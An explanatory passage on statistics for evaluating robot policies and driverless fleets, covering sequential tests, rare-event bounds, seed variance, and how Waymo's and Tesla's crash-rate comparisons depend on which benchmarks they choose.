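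Suppose robot A succeeds in 16 of 20 runs and robot B in 12 of 20. Their confidence intervals, 58–92 percent and 39–78 percent, overlap substantially, but a proper comparison requires testing the difference between their success rates.

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If the 28 successes and 12 failures were split at random into two groups of 20, the groups would differ by at least four successes about 30 percent of the time. This percentage is the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference significant when it is below 5 percent. A gap of 16 to 12 is therefore quite compatible with two equally good robots, but also with A being much better.

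Overlapping intervals don't prove that a difference is due to chance. With the same percentages over 80 runs each (64 and 48 successes), the intervals still just touch at 70 percent, but the p-value is about 1 percent.

The number of runs needed depends on the true gap between the robots' success rates, which the evaluator has to guess in advance. If the true rates are 80 and 60 percent, about 82 runs per robot give an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. With 40 runs each, the chance is only about 50 percent. Smaller gaps require many more runs, and *Physical AI* gives a figure of about 356 per robot for rates of 60 and 70 percent.

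Starting both robots from the same positions can reduce the number of runs needed. A position where both succeed or both fail gives no information about which is better, so the test uses only the positions where their results differ. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that detecting a 20-point gap in success rate takes 57 matched pairs if the results differ at 30 percent of positions. If they differ at 50 percent, it takes 96 pairs, which is no improvement over unmatched runs.

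Testing many robots or tasks also makes it more likely that some results will be wrong by chance. Scoring twelve methods on seven measures produces 84 intervals, and if these are 95% confidence intervals, about four will miss the true value even if the statistics are correct. Similarly, chance alone would produce about one significant result in twenty comparisons, so a paper that highlights one such result out of twenty has weak evidence of a real difference.

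### Checking the results along the way

Robot runs are slow and their results arrive one at a time, so an evaluator may be tempted to stop as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, or to add ten more runs when it is 0.07.

An ordinary test limits false positives to 5 percent only if the evaluator fixes the number of runs beforehand and tests once. Each extra check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. For two equally good robots and many runs, five evenly spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false positive to about 14 percent, and ten raise it to about 19 percent. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) confirmed the problem in simulation by repeatedly applying Barnard's test, which is commonly used to compare two success rates.

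STEP is a sequential test, so the evaluator may check the results after every run. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of runs and an overall false-positive limit, such as 5 percent. STEP divides this limit equally among the runs and calculates in advance which success counts justify stopping after each one.

In one experiment, a robot tried to fold a towel using an early and a later version of the same policy. The early version succeeded in 56 percent of its 50 runs and the later version in 92 percent. STEP would have needed only 19 runs of each version to reach a decision, or 23 if it had allowed for a maximum of 500 runs instead of 50. But when two policies succeeded at placing a carrot on a plate in 68 and 76 percent of 100 runs each, neither STEP nor the other sequential tests could reach a decision.

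### Graded scores in *Beyond Binary Success*

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, a sequential test that also accepts partial credit, as graded scores between 0 and 1. It works like a series of bets that the new policy is better than the old one:

1. Start with evidence X = 1.
2. Choose a stake ξ between 0 and 1, using only earlier results.
3. Run each policy once and record the scores, r_new and r_old.
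4. Multiply X by 1 + ξ × (r_new − r_old).
5. If X has reached 20, stop and conclude that the new policy is better. Otherwise return to step 2, until the runs are used up.

If the new policy is no better, the multiplier averages at most 1, so X doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that there is at most a 1 in 20 (5 percent) chance that X ever reaches 20, however often the evaluator looks. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20.

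If success is scored as 1, failure as 0 and the stake is always 0.5, each pair that only the new policy wins multiplies X by 1.5, and each pair that only the old one wins halves it. Eight wins without a loss raise X to 25.6 and end the test. The 16 and 12 successes from the earlier example wouldn't be enough to end it even if A won four pairs and the other 16 were ties, because X would reach only 2⁴ = 16 with the largest possible stake.

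Graded scores help because two failed runs no longer have to count as a tie. If the new policy completes three-quarters of a task and the old one completes a quarter, a stake of 0.5 multiplies X by 1.25.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues applied the test to recorded runs from a large earlier study, comparing two policies on each of ten tasks. One policy had been trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned, and the other had been trained from scratch on that task alone. The graded scores had six to eight levels, set before testing. The table gives total runs for both policies, including all of a task's runs if the test reached no decision.

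| Method | Five simulated tasks | Five real-robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, graded | 598 | 286 |
| WSR, an older sequential method, graded | 604 | 260 |

With graded scores, N-SCORE used 70 percent fewer runs than the fixed design in simulation and 43 percent fewer on real robots. It used 53 percent fewer runs than STEP in simulation and 24 percent fewer on real robots. Most of the gain seems to come from the graded scores rather than from N-SCORE itself, since WSR did about as well in simulation and better on the real robots. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage in a separate comparison of four policies with continuous scores, where it used 1,419 runs and WSR used 1,881.

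The savings also depend on the fixed design, which used an arbitrary 50 real runs per policy and task. One simulated task and one real task remained undecided under every method.

A graded test measures partial progress rather than success rates. It would quickly rank robot C from the earlier partial-credit example, which never finishes its task, above robot D, which finishes 60 percent of the time. Needing fewer runs is worthwhile only if partial progress is what the evaluator cares about, or if it reliably correlates with success.

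The 5 percent limit applies to how often the test detects an improvement when there is none. *Beyond Binary Success* states it in one theorem as a limit on the chance that a detected improvement is false, which doesn't follow. Suppose a team tests 100 changes, of which 10 are real improvements, and the test detects 80 percent of those. It will detect about 8 real improvements and, among the other 90 changes, about 4.5 false ones, so about 36 percent of the improvements it detects will be false.

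Stopping early also affects the reported success rates. A test tends to stop when the gap happens to look large, so the measured gap is often too big, and an ordinary Wilson interval is no longer valid. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends a confidence sequence instead, which is wider but remains valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

### Rare events and the rule of three

An event that hasn't happened yet may still have a substantial rate. If a car has a small probability p of a certain kind of crash in each mile, and miles are independent, the chance of no such crash in N miles is

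(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting e^(−pN) = 0.05 gives pN = ln 20 = 2.996, so

upper bound ≈ 3 / N

This is the rule of three, which also applies to robot runs. Generalist's streak of 86 folded T-shirts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3/86, or 3.5 percent, if the streak was the whole test rather than the best part of a longer one.

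Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to fatal crashes. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death is

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance, assuming no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Deaths count regardless of fault because the fatality rate for human drivers includes them all.

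Even then, the fleet has only shown that its death rate is probably no higher than the human one. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

The largest driverless fleets have now reached the first of these distances. In August 2026, Waymo reported more than 200 million fully autonomous miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In late October, the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 reported in *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026) that Alphabet's chief executive had said Waymo had passed 300 million.

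That total covers several years and many versions of the software, and an old version's record is only partial evidence about a new one. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports a current pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, so a new version would need more than 16 months to cover 275 million miles by itself. Developers therefore also rely on more frequent events, such as injury crashes, where the comparison depends heavily on which human benchmark they choose.

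### Seeds, training runs and simulators

Repeating a test many times measures one trained network's performance precisely, but it doesn't show how good the training method is, because training also involves chance. Two networks trained by the same method can drive quite differently if their random seeds differ. The seed fixes a program's random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training data.

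Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, trained each version of their CARLA agent three times and evaluated each copy three times on 16 routes. These are some of the driving scores, with the standard deviation between trained copies:

| Version | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Original TransFuser | 39 ± 9 |
| New decoder | 43 ± 6 |
| New decoder and augmented training data | 49 ± 8 |
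| Separate path and speed, most likely speed | 40 ± 1 |
| Separate path and speed, weighted average speed | 50 ± 3 |

The first improvement, from 39 to 43, is smaller than its standard error of about 6 points. Even the 10-point gain from the original to the third version could be chance with only three copies of each. The last comparison, 40 against 50, is much more convincing because those copies varied little. If a team published only the best of three copies, it would raise the reported score by about 7.6 points on average for a method whose copies have a standard deviation of 9.

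How an evaluator divides the available tests also matters:

variance of the average = training variance / copies + evaluation variance / (copies × evaluations per copy)

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 8 points between separately trained copies of a system and 4 points between evaluations of one copy. Nine evaluations of a single copy give the mean score a standard error of 8.1 points. Three evaluations of each of three copies reduce it to 4.8, and one evaluation of each of nine copies reduces it to 3.0. But training often takes far more resources than testing, so training nine copies may be impractical.

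The simulator also adds variation, through the behaviour of other traffic and sometimes through software faults. Jia and colleagues report that some agents drove to places that made CARLA crash before it produced a score, and that they scored those routes as zero. On long routes, infractions add to the variation. The three driving scores in their red-light example have a standard deviation of about 19 points.

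Even on Bench2Drive's short routes, runs of one model vary by 5 points, which is more than the gap in driving score between the leading camera-based agents. DiffRefiner succeeds on about three more of the 220 routes than SparseDriveV2.

Results for individual skills are even less certain. TransFuser++ scored 40 percent on giving way, but over only ten routes, so the interval runs from 17 to 69 percent. It scored 83 percent on emergency braking over 60 routes, with an interval of 72 to 91 percent. Giving way looks like a weakness, but it is hard to tell how serious it is.

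### Runs that are not independent

All the formulas for runs above assume that each run is a separate draw. Ten runs from the same starting position, or ten items picked in one session, often succeed or fail together. If a test has k groups of m runs each, and ρ is the correlation between runs in a group, it is worth roughly

effective number of runs = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If a robot runs ten times from each of ten starting positions, and outcomes from the same position have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 runs provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. The towel-folding experiment used five starting positions ten times each, so its 50 runs are much better evidence about those five positions than about others.

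Evaluators can allow for this by treating each group as a single unit. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control robots, has 40 tasks with three variants each, and its significance tests keep the variants of each task together. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the first attempt in 50.0 percent of the 120 cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 47.5 percent, a difference that was not significant. Arkhangelskiy resamples whole runs when calculating intervals, because the items picked in one run share the same scene.

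The same principle applies to claims about new objects or routes. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, testing 20 unfamiliar objects five times each gives an uncertainty of about 20 points, and reducing it to 10 points takes about 93 objects. Testing the original 20 objects a thousand times wouldn't help much.

### More runs in the same setting

A narrow interval applies only to the conditions of the test. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 runs per task to detect differences of less than 10 points. But 100 runs in a simulator can give a precise figure that is wrong for a real robot. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated runs and 47 of 50 real ones on the same task.

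Small changes to a real scene can sharply change a robot's success rate. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues had a robot clean up a spill in a scene with a white towel and a short blue mug, as in its training data, and it succeeded in 80 percent of 50 runs. With a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug, the same policy succeeded in 28 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first result is 67 to 89 percent. More runs with the original objects would have narrowed that interval without revealing the drop. An evaluator with time for 100 more runs would usually learn more by spreading them over new objects, lighting and positions.

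Driverless fleets face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. A crash rate averaged over hundreds of millions of miles can be very precise and still hide such a problem, because construction zones make up only a small part of those miles.

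## Comparing crash rates on public roads

A fleet's crash rate is the number of crashes involving its vehicles divided by the miles they drove. Evaluators judge this rate by comparing it with a benchmark, usually the rate for human drivers in the same places. The result depends on which crashes, miles and drivers they count.

In the United States, the crash counts come mostly from companies' reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not the miles those vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that other companies don't, so researchers can't calculate meaningful crash rates for them.

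### Matching the fleet with the benchmark

Human benchmarks usually come from police reports, which can be used to count either crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits another car after 100 miles has done equally well, yet it looks twice as bad against a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles. According to Waymo, US police reports for 2022 give 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate should be compared with the crashed-vehicle rate.

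Crash rates also depend on the mix of roads. Suppose people crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million on city streets, and drive the same number of miles on each, for an average of 2.5. A fleet with the same crash rate as people on each kind of road, but with 80 percent of its miles on freeways, would average 1.6, which is 36 percent lower even though the fleet drives no more safely.

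Some companies publish miles between crashes instead of crashes per mile, which makes improvements harder to compare. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles between crashes removes 25 percent of the crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 adds the same number of miles but removes 50 percent.

### The IIHS study of Waymo

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers.

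The analysis started with 1,692 federal crash records of several companies' vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. Of these, 736 remained after excluding incidents that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved a car under manual control, along with two that had no usable description.

Many of these crashes were trivial, because the federal order originally covered any physical contact. People rarely call the police about a scratched bumper, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, disregarding the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

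Those cars drove 49.96 million miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. The human rate in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. Both rates exclude freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

The definition of a crash makes an enormous difference:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
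|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 driverless crashes in the sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" or "maybe" reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is unfair to Waymo because it compares Waymo's scratches with human drivers' police-reported crashes. The second depends on the researchers' subjective judgements about which crashes were reportable, but the errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. To reach that number, the researchers would have to have wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded.

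Waymo's cars had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, 81 percent below the comparison rate of 1.49. The reduction would be 72 percent if another seven crashes of unknown severity all caused injuries. Part of the difference arises because 31 of the 64 crashed cars had nobody inside who could be hurt.

Results for particular kinds of crash are less certain. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but this figure is based on two crashes. Its cars were hit from behind 40 percent less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

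### Why Austin looks different

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin result is based on two crashes, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether Waymo drives worse than humans there. The 95 percent interval for Waymo's rate in Austin runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, and with one fewer crash, the rate would have been 48 percent below the human one.

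The human rates also depend on local reporting rules. Arizona drivers have to report crashes with damage above $300, while the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000, so the same driving produces more reported crashes in Phoenix.

Combining cities can distort a comparison if the fleet and the human drivers divide their miles among those cities differently. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city makes little difference here. It changes the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84, and Waymo's rate is still 67 percent below it.

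### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. These are its crash rates per million miles on surface streets, meaning roads other than freeways:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
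| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car, or in the human driver's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Counting only crashes that involve injuries or airbag deployments avoids most disputes about minor damage, but serious crashes are rare. The 95 percent reduction in the first row is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

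Waymo raises the human benchmark for injury crashes by almost half to account for the estimated 32 percent that people never report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo also weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile.

San Francisco shows how much the benchmark can matter. This table compares Waymo's injury-crash rate there, 0.67 per million miles, with three human rates.

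| Human benchmark for San Francisco | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, police reports for the wider urban area | 1.27 | −47% |
| The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 1.87 | −64% |
| Waymo's benchmark | 6.71 | −90% |

The comparison is rough because the data cover different years, but most of the gap probably comes from geography. The IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's uses county data weighted towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's approach seems to match its driving better, but its result depends heavily on the weighting. Waymo publishes the crash counts and mileage for small map areas, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

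Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. It had 12 airbag crashes at intersections, compared with the 241 predicted by the benchmark. In front-to-rear crashes, it had 34, compared with a predicted 57. A single percentage for all crashes would be a poor guide to Waymo's advantage on a road where most crashes are front-to-rear.

### Objections to the comparison

The most important limitation is where the cars have driven. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the cars are safer "on a limited scale". The cities in Waymo's comparison get almost no snow. The published rates also leave out freeways, so they can't show whether the construction-zone problems that led Waymo to pause freeway rides in November 2026 had made those rides more dangerous than human driving. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues,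 2025) calculates separate human benchmarks for freeways, which would allow that comparison once Waymo has enough freeway miles.

Much of the evidence also comes from Waymo, which supplies the mileage and employs all five researchers behind the freeway benchmarks. Companies also file the crash reports themselves. Cruise, a former competitor, agreed to a consent order with NHTSA after failing to fully report a crash involving a pedestrian. Waymo replies that federal law requires its reports, that NHTSA can investigate inconsistencies, and that journals have peer-reviewed its methods.

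The IIHS study provides a partial check because its researchers judged the crashes themselves and used a simpler benchmark. They still relied on the mileage Waymo reported, but to hide a human-level crash rate, Waymo would have had to report more than three times the miles it drove, which seems very unlikely.

Another objection, raised by Goodall (2021), is that average crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that matches the average crashes less often than those drivers but more often than sober, attentive ones. Waymo replies that the average shows the effect of replacing the driving people actually do. It would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Beating the average is good evidence that a car improves road safety, but weaker evidence that it drives as well as a careful person.

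### Fault and insurance claims

In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman considers whether a fleet's safety record should include crashes that others caused. Leaving them out can change the crash rate greatly. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes. Those 10 amount to 0.20 crashes per million miles. The human rate of 4.06 includes drivers who were not at fault, so it is not valid to compare the two rates and credit Waymo with a 95 percent reduction.

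Leaving out crashes in which the autonomous vehicle was not judged at fault can also hide bad driving. In 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the person and probably made the injuries worse. An evaluator who considered only who caused the first impact would miss the robotaxi's part in the harm. Counting all crashes avoids this problem, and a separate count by fault can help explain the total.

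Insurers need to know who was responsible for a crash and how much the damage cost, and crash counts show neither. Liability claims help show responsibility, because they concern harm for which someone holds the insured party responsible. Waymo describes a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering about 25 million miles, in which Waymo's property-damage claims were 88 percent lower than those of the general population of human drivers and its bodily-injury claims were 92 percent lower. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, they were 86 and 90 percent lower.

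This comparison partly addresses the objection that Waymo's cars are simply newer than most. It doesn't show how much claims cost, since a fleet could have few but expensive claims. Insurers would also need the amount paid on each claim and enough detail to identify its cause.

### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes the car, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports Tesla's count of 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles. Tesla has claimed at different times that FSD is ten times and seven times safer than the average US driver.

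A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026), found that Tesla compares its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with a US average that includes all crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many of those crashes are less severe. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, compared Tesla's airbag crashes with US airbag crashes, which reduced the tenfold advantage to about threefold. If the same correction applied to the later claim, it would reduce the advantage from seven times to a little over two.

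Even the corrected figure doesn't show that FSD is safer than people. Reuters and the researchers it consulted identified several other problems:

- Teslas are on average 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for all US vehicles, and newer cars of many brands have better safety equipment.
- Drivers use FSD mostly on highways and can turn it off when traffic gets difficult.
- Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while federal reporting covers the previous 30.
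- A person supervises FSD and prevents some of its crashes, so the rate measures the driver and the software together.

The time limit matters when a driver takes over from a system that has already put the car in danger. If the driver takes control eight seconds before hitting a barrier, the federal count includes the crash and Tesla's does not. A letter to NHTSA from Senators Markey and Blumenthal (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) adds that a severe crash can disable the equipment that sends data to Tesla.

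Tesla argues that tow-away crashes are the closest match in the federal data, because most police-reported crashes are too minor and fatal crashes are too severe. But Reuters notes that the same data identify crashes in which airbags deployed. Tesla acknowledges that its estimate has limitations and says its best evidence is the comparison between FSD and manually driven Teslas. That comparison removes most of the difference in vehicle age, but drivers still choose when to use FSD.

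Tesla reports highway and non-highway driving separately, which should help account for the difference in roads. But the federal data don't split the US average this way, so Tesla divides it using the pattern of crashes in its own manually driven cars. This assumes that other cars have the same relative risk on the two types of road. Koopman concludes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that none of the headline claims in Tesla's November 2025 report stands up to scrutiny. The evidence seems insufficient to say whether FSD reduces crashes, but none of these objections proves that it increases them.

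### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. It reported that the cars crashed four times as often as people when compared with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles, and eight times as often when compared with a figure of one crash per 500,000 miles, attributed to NHTSA.

The second benchmark is close to the national rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, so it probably counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. At 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, human drivers would have about 2.6 crashes over the same distance, and Tesla's 14 would be roughly five times as many. This still exaggerates the difference, because companies report crashes that many drivers would not.

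More recently, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 24 crashes of Teslas with nobody inside supervising, using federal reports through September 2026. Over nearly 2 million miles, that is about 12 crashes per million miles, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 8 to 18. Waymo's rate was 7.45, counting all its reported crashes under older rules that covered more minor incidents. Tesla's record looks worse, although the cities and years differ and the number of crashes is small.

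Motorhead also found five crashes since July 2025 in which a remote operator was driving. In four of them, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the operator took over. Excluding these crashes would give a better estimate of how often the software crashes while driving, but a worse estimate for the whole service, since passengers are exposed to both kinds of driving.

The wording of a safety claim can matter as much as the crash count. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* reported the company's claim in July 2026. Motorhead counted three driverless crashes a month from May to July. Tesla's AI chief said that in the reported incidents, others hit stationary robotaxis, so "notable" appears to exclude crashes that would count in Waymo's published rates if they caused an injury or deployed an airbag.

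Readers can check such claims only if the crash descriptions are public. Tesla initially withheld descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information. Electrek reports that Tesla later released them for 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car.

### Miles per disengagement

While a test car has a safety driver, evaluators can also measure the miles driven per disengagement, which is when the automated system stops driving and a person takes control. California published these figures for companies testing on its roads, which gave the public some measure of progress while the fleets were too small for crash rates to be informative.

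Lampinen describes early results in which Waymo had 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles (about one every 13,200 miles) and Cruise had 0.082 (about one every 12,200). Given their mileage, that amounts to around 110 disengagements for Waymo and 68 for Cruise, so chance alone could easily explain the difference.

The larger problem is that safety drivers differ in when they take over. Suppose two companies test identical software for 10,000 miles. One tells its drivers to intervene whenever the car hesitates, and they do so 20 times. The other tells them to wait until a collision seems likely, and they intervene twice. The second company appears ten times better, although its software is the same and its testing may be more dangerous.

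Disengagements also differ in importance. Taking over to avoid missing an exit counts the same as braking for a pedestrian the car hasn't detected. Testing on easy roads improves the figure. Once a company removes its safety drivers, the measure no longer applies in the same way, even if remote staff still help the cars.

Counting interventions can still be useful inside one company if the routes and the rules for taking over stay the same. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that screens in a Utah office displayed miles between interventions for FSD, and one said the number went up and down without consistent improvement. A company could make the count more informative by recording the reason for each intervention and estimating in simulation whether the car would have crashed without it.

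California also requires companies testing automated cars to report crashes with any amount of property damage. Those reports don't depend on a safety driver's decision to intervene, but they include many crashes too minor to compare with those in police reports.

### Harm without a collision

A robotaxi can endanger people without hitting anything, for example by stopping in front of an ambulance so that the patient arrives at hospital ten minutes late. Waymo's crash rates don't include such delays, though they do include crashes in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi that has stopped unexpectedly.

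The senators' letter cites an April 2026 report that five Waymo cars blocked first responders during a shooting. It also cites the Reuters investigation and a National Transportation Safety Board case, HWY26FH007, on dangerous behaviour around school buses and pedestrians. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that teams worked specifically on FSD's difficulty recognising school buses, and two had seen clips of cars failing to stop for them. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous because children may be crossing, but usually nobody is hit.

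Federal investigators do look at some of these behaviours. According to Reuters, NHTSA is investigating dozens of cases in which Teslas using FSD ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a separate petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis sped in active school zones, which the agency opened for review on October 9. The petition covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists four incident reports, with no crashes or injuries. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the allegations justify a full investigation.

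Crash rates also don't measure how often riders are left in the wrong place. A Reuters reporter who took three Tesla robotaxi rides in Dallas was dropped about 15 minutes' walk from the destination each time, although the destination was inside the advertised service area. For many passengers this is an inconvenience, but it could be dangerous for someone who can't walk far or is alone at night.

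The senators want NHTSA to require reports of blocked emergency vehicles, sudden stops, traffic violations and incidents involving school buses, together with each fleet's mileage. NHTSA says its current reporting order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. More reports would help with comparisons only if each type of incident were divided by a suitable measure of exposure. As with red lights, evaluators should divide school-bus violations by the number of stopped buses a fleet encountered, not by its mileage. For blocked emergency vehicles, the length of each delay matters as well as the number of incidents.

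## Recording how a run failed

Two robots that each fail 20 percent of the time may need different repairs. In their 2024 review, Gavenski and colleagues found no robotics paper that gave any intuition about its failures. They consider such intuition crucial for judging whether a result is good. They could see why researchers leave it out, since studying failed runs takes more work than counting them and the result is partly a qualitative judgement, unlike a time or a percentage.

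Many papers from 2025 and 2026 describe their failed runs, usually by assigning each one a label, called a failure mode, and counting the labels. This partly answers both objections, because written rules make the labels less subjective and software can apply some of the rules. Most of these papers describe what went wrong without establishing why. It is hard to say how common the practice has become.

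### Failure modes for robot arms

Yang, Eppner and colleagues propose five failure modes for robot arms:

| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed grasp | The robot never gets hold of the object | The gripper closes beside the cup |
| Dropped object | The robot grasps the object, then loses it | The cup slips out on the way to the shelf |
| Invalid action | The policy outputs a movement that no robot could carry out | The policy commands the gripper to pass through the table |
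| Unreachable target | The arm's build keeps it from reaching the target | The shelf is 10 cm beyond the arm's reach |
| Wrong plan | The robot makes a poor decision or misreads the goal | The robot fetches a bowl instead of the cup |

An observer can usually recognise the first two failure types on video, but identifying invalid actions and unreachable targets requires the robot's logs. Identifying a wrong plan can require guessing the policy's goal, since a gripper that closes beside the cup may have been moving toward something else.

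Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, show how useful such counts can be. They labelled 611 runs in which three policies tried to pick up a given object in cluttered simulated rooms. The robot succeeded in only 92. These are the other 519:

| Failure mode | Runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Touched no object that it could grasp | 177 | 34% |
| Touched the right object but failed to grasp it | 159 | 31% |
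| Went for the wrong object | 157 | 30% |
| Hit clutter on the way to the right object | 26 | 5% |

Better grasping would address fewer than a third of these failures. In more crowded scenes, going for the wrong object accounted for almost all of the drop in success, so a developer would probably gain more from improving how the policies identify the target.

### Two driving agents with similar success rates

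For driving, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, separate faults involving the fixed road layout from faults involving traffic and signals:

static infraction rate = (collisions with the road layout + departures from the lane) / routes

dynamic infraction rate = (collisions with road users + red lights run + stop signs run) / routes

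They introduced these rates because driving score and success rate tended not to show how their planners failed. They compared four planners on Bench2Drive. Two predict a single plan, and two use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it into one of several possible plans. In each pair, one planner outputs positions at set times and the other outputs a path and a speed separately.

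| Planner | Success rate | Static infractions per route | Dynamic infractions per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan, timed positions | 51.7% | 0.185 | 0.505 |
| Single plan, separate path and speed | 57.4% | 0.055 | 0.447 |
| Diffusion, timed positions | 56.2% | 0.147 | 0.391 |
| Diffusion, separate path and speed | 59.4% | 0.094 | 0.423 |

The planners in the two middle rows fail about equally often, on 42.6 and 43.8 percent of routes. Over Bench2Drive's 220 routes, the single-plan planner would commit about 12 static and 98 dynamic infractions, and the diffusion planner about 32 static and 86 dynamic.

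The single-plan version already keeps to the road fairly well, so its developer would concentrate on braking for traffic and signals. The diffusion version needs that work too, but it also has a steering problem. Separating path and speed might help with the steering, since it reduced static infractions for both kinds of planner in the table.

Holtz and colleagues are only roughly right to interpret static infractions as steering errors and dynamic ones mainly as speed errors. A steering error can raise the dynamic rate if the car swerves into a vehicle in the next lane, and excessive speed can raise the static rate if the car leaves its lane on a bend.

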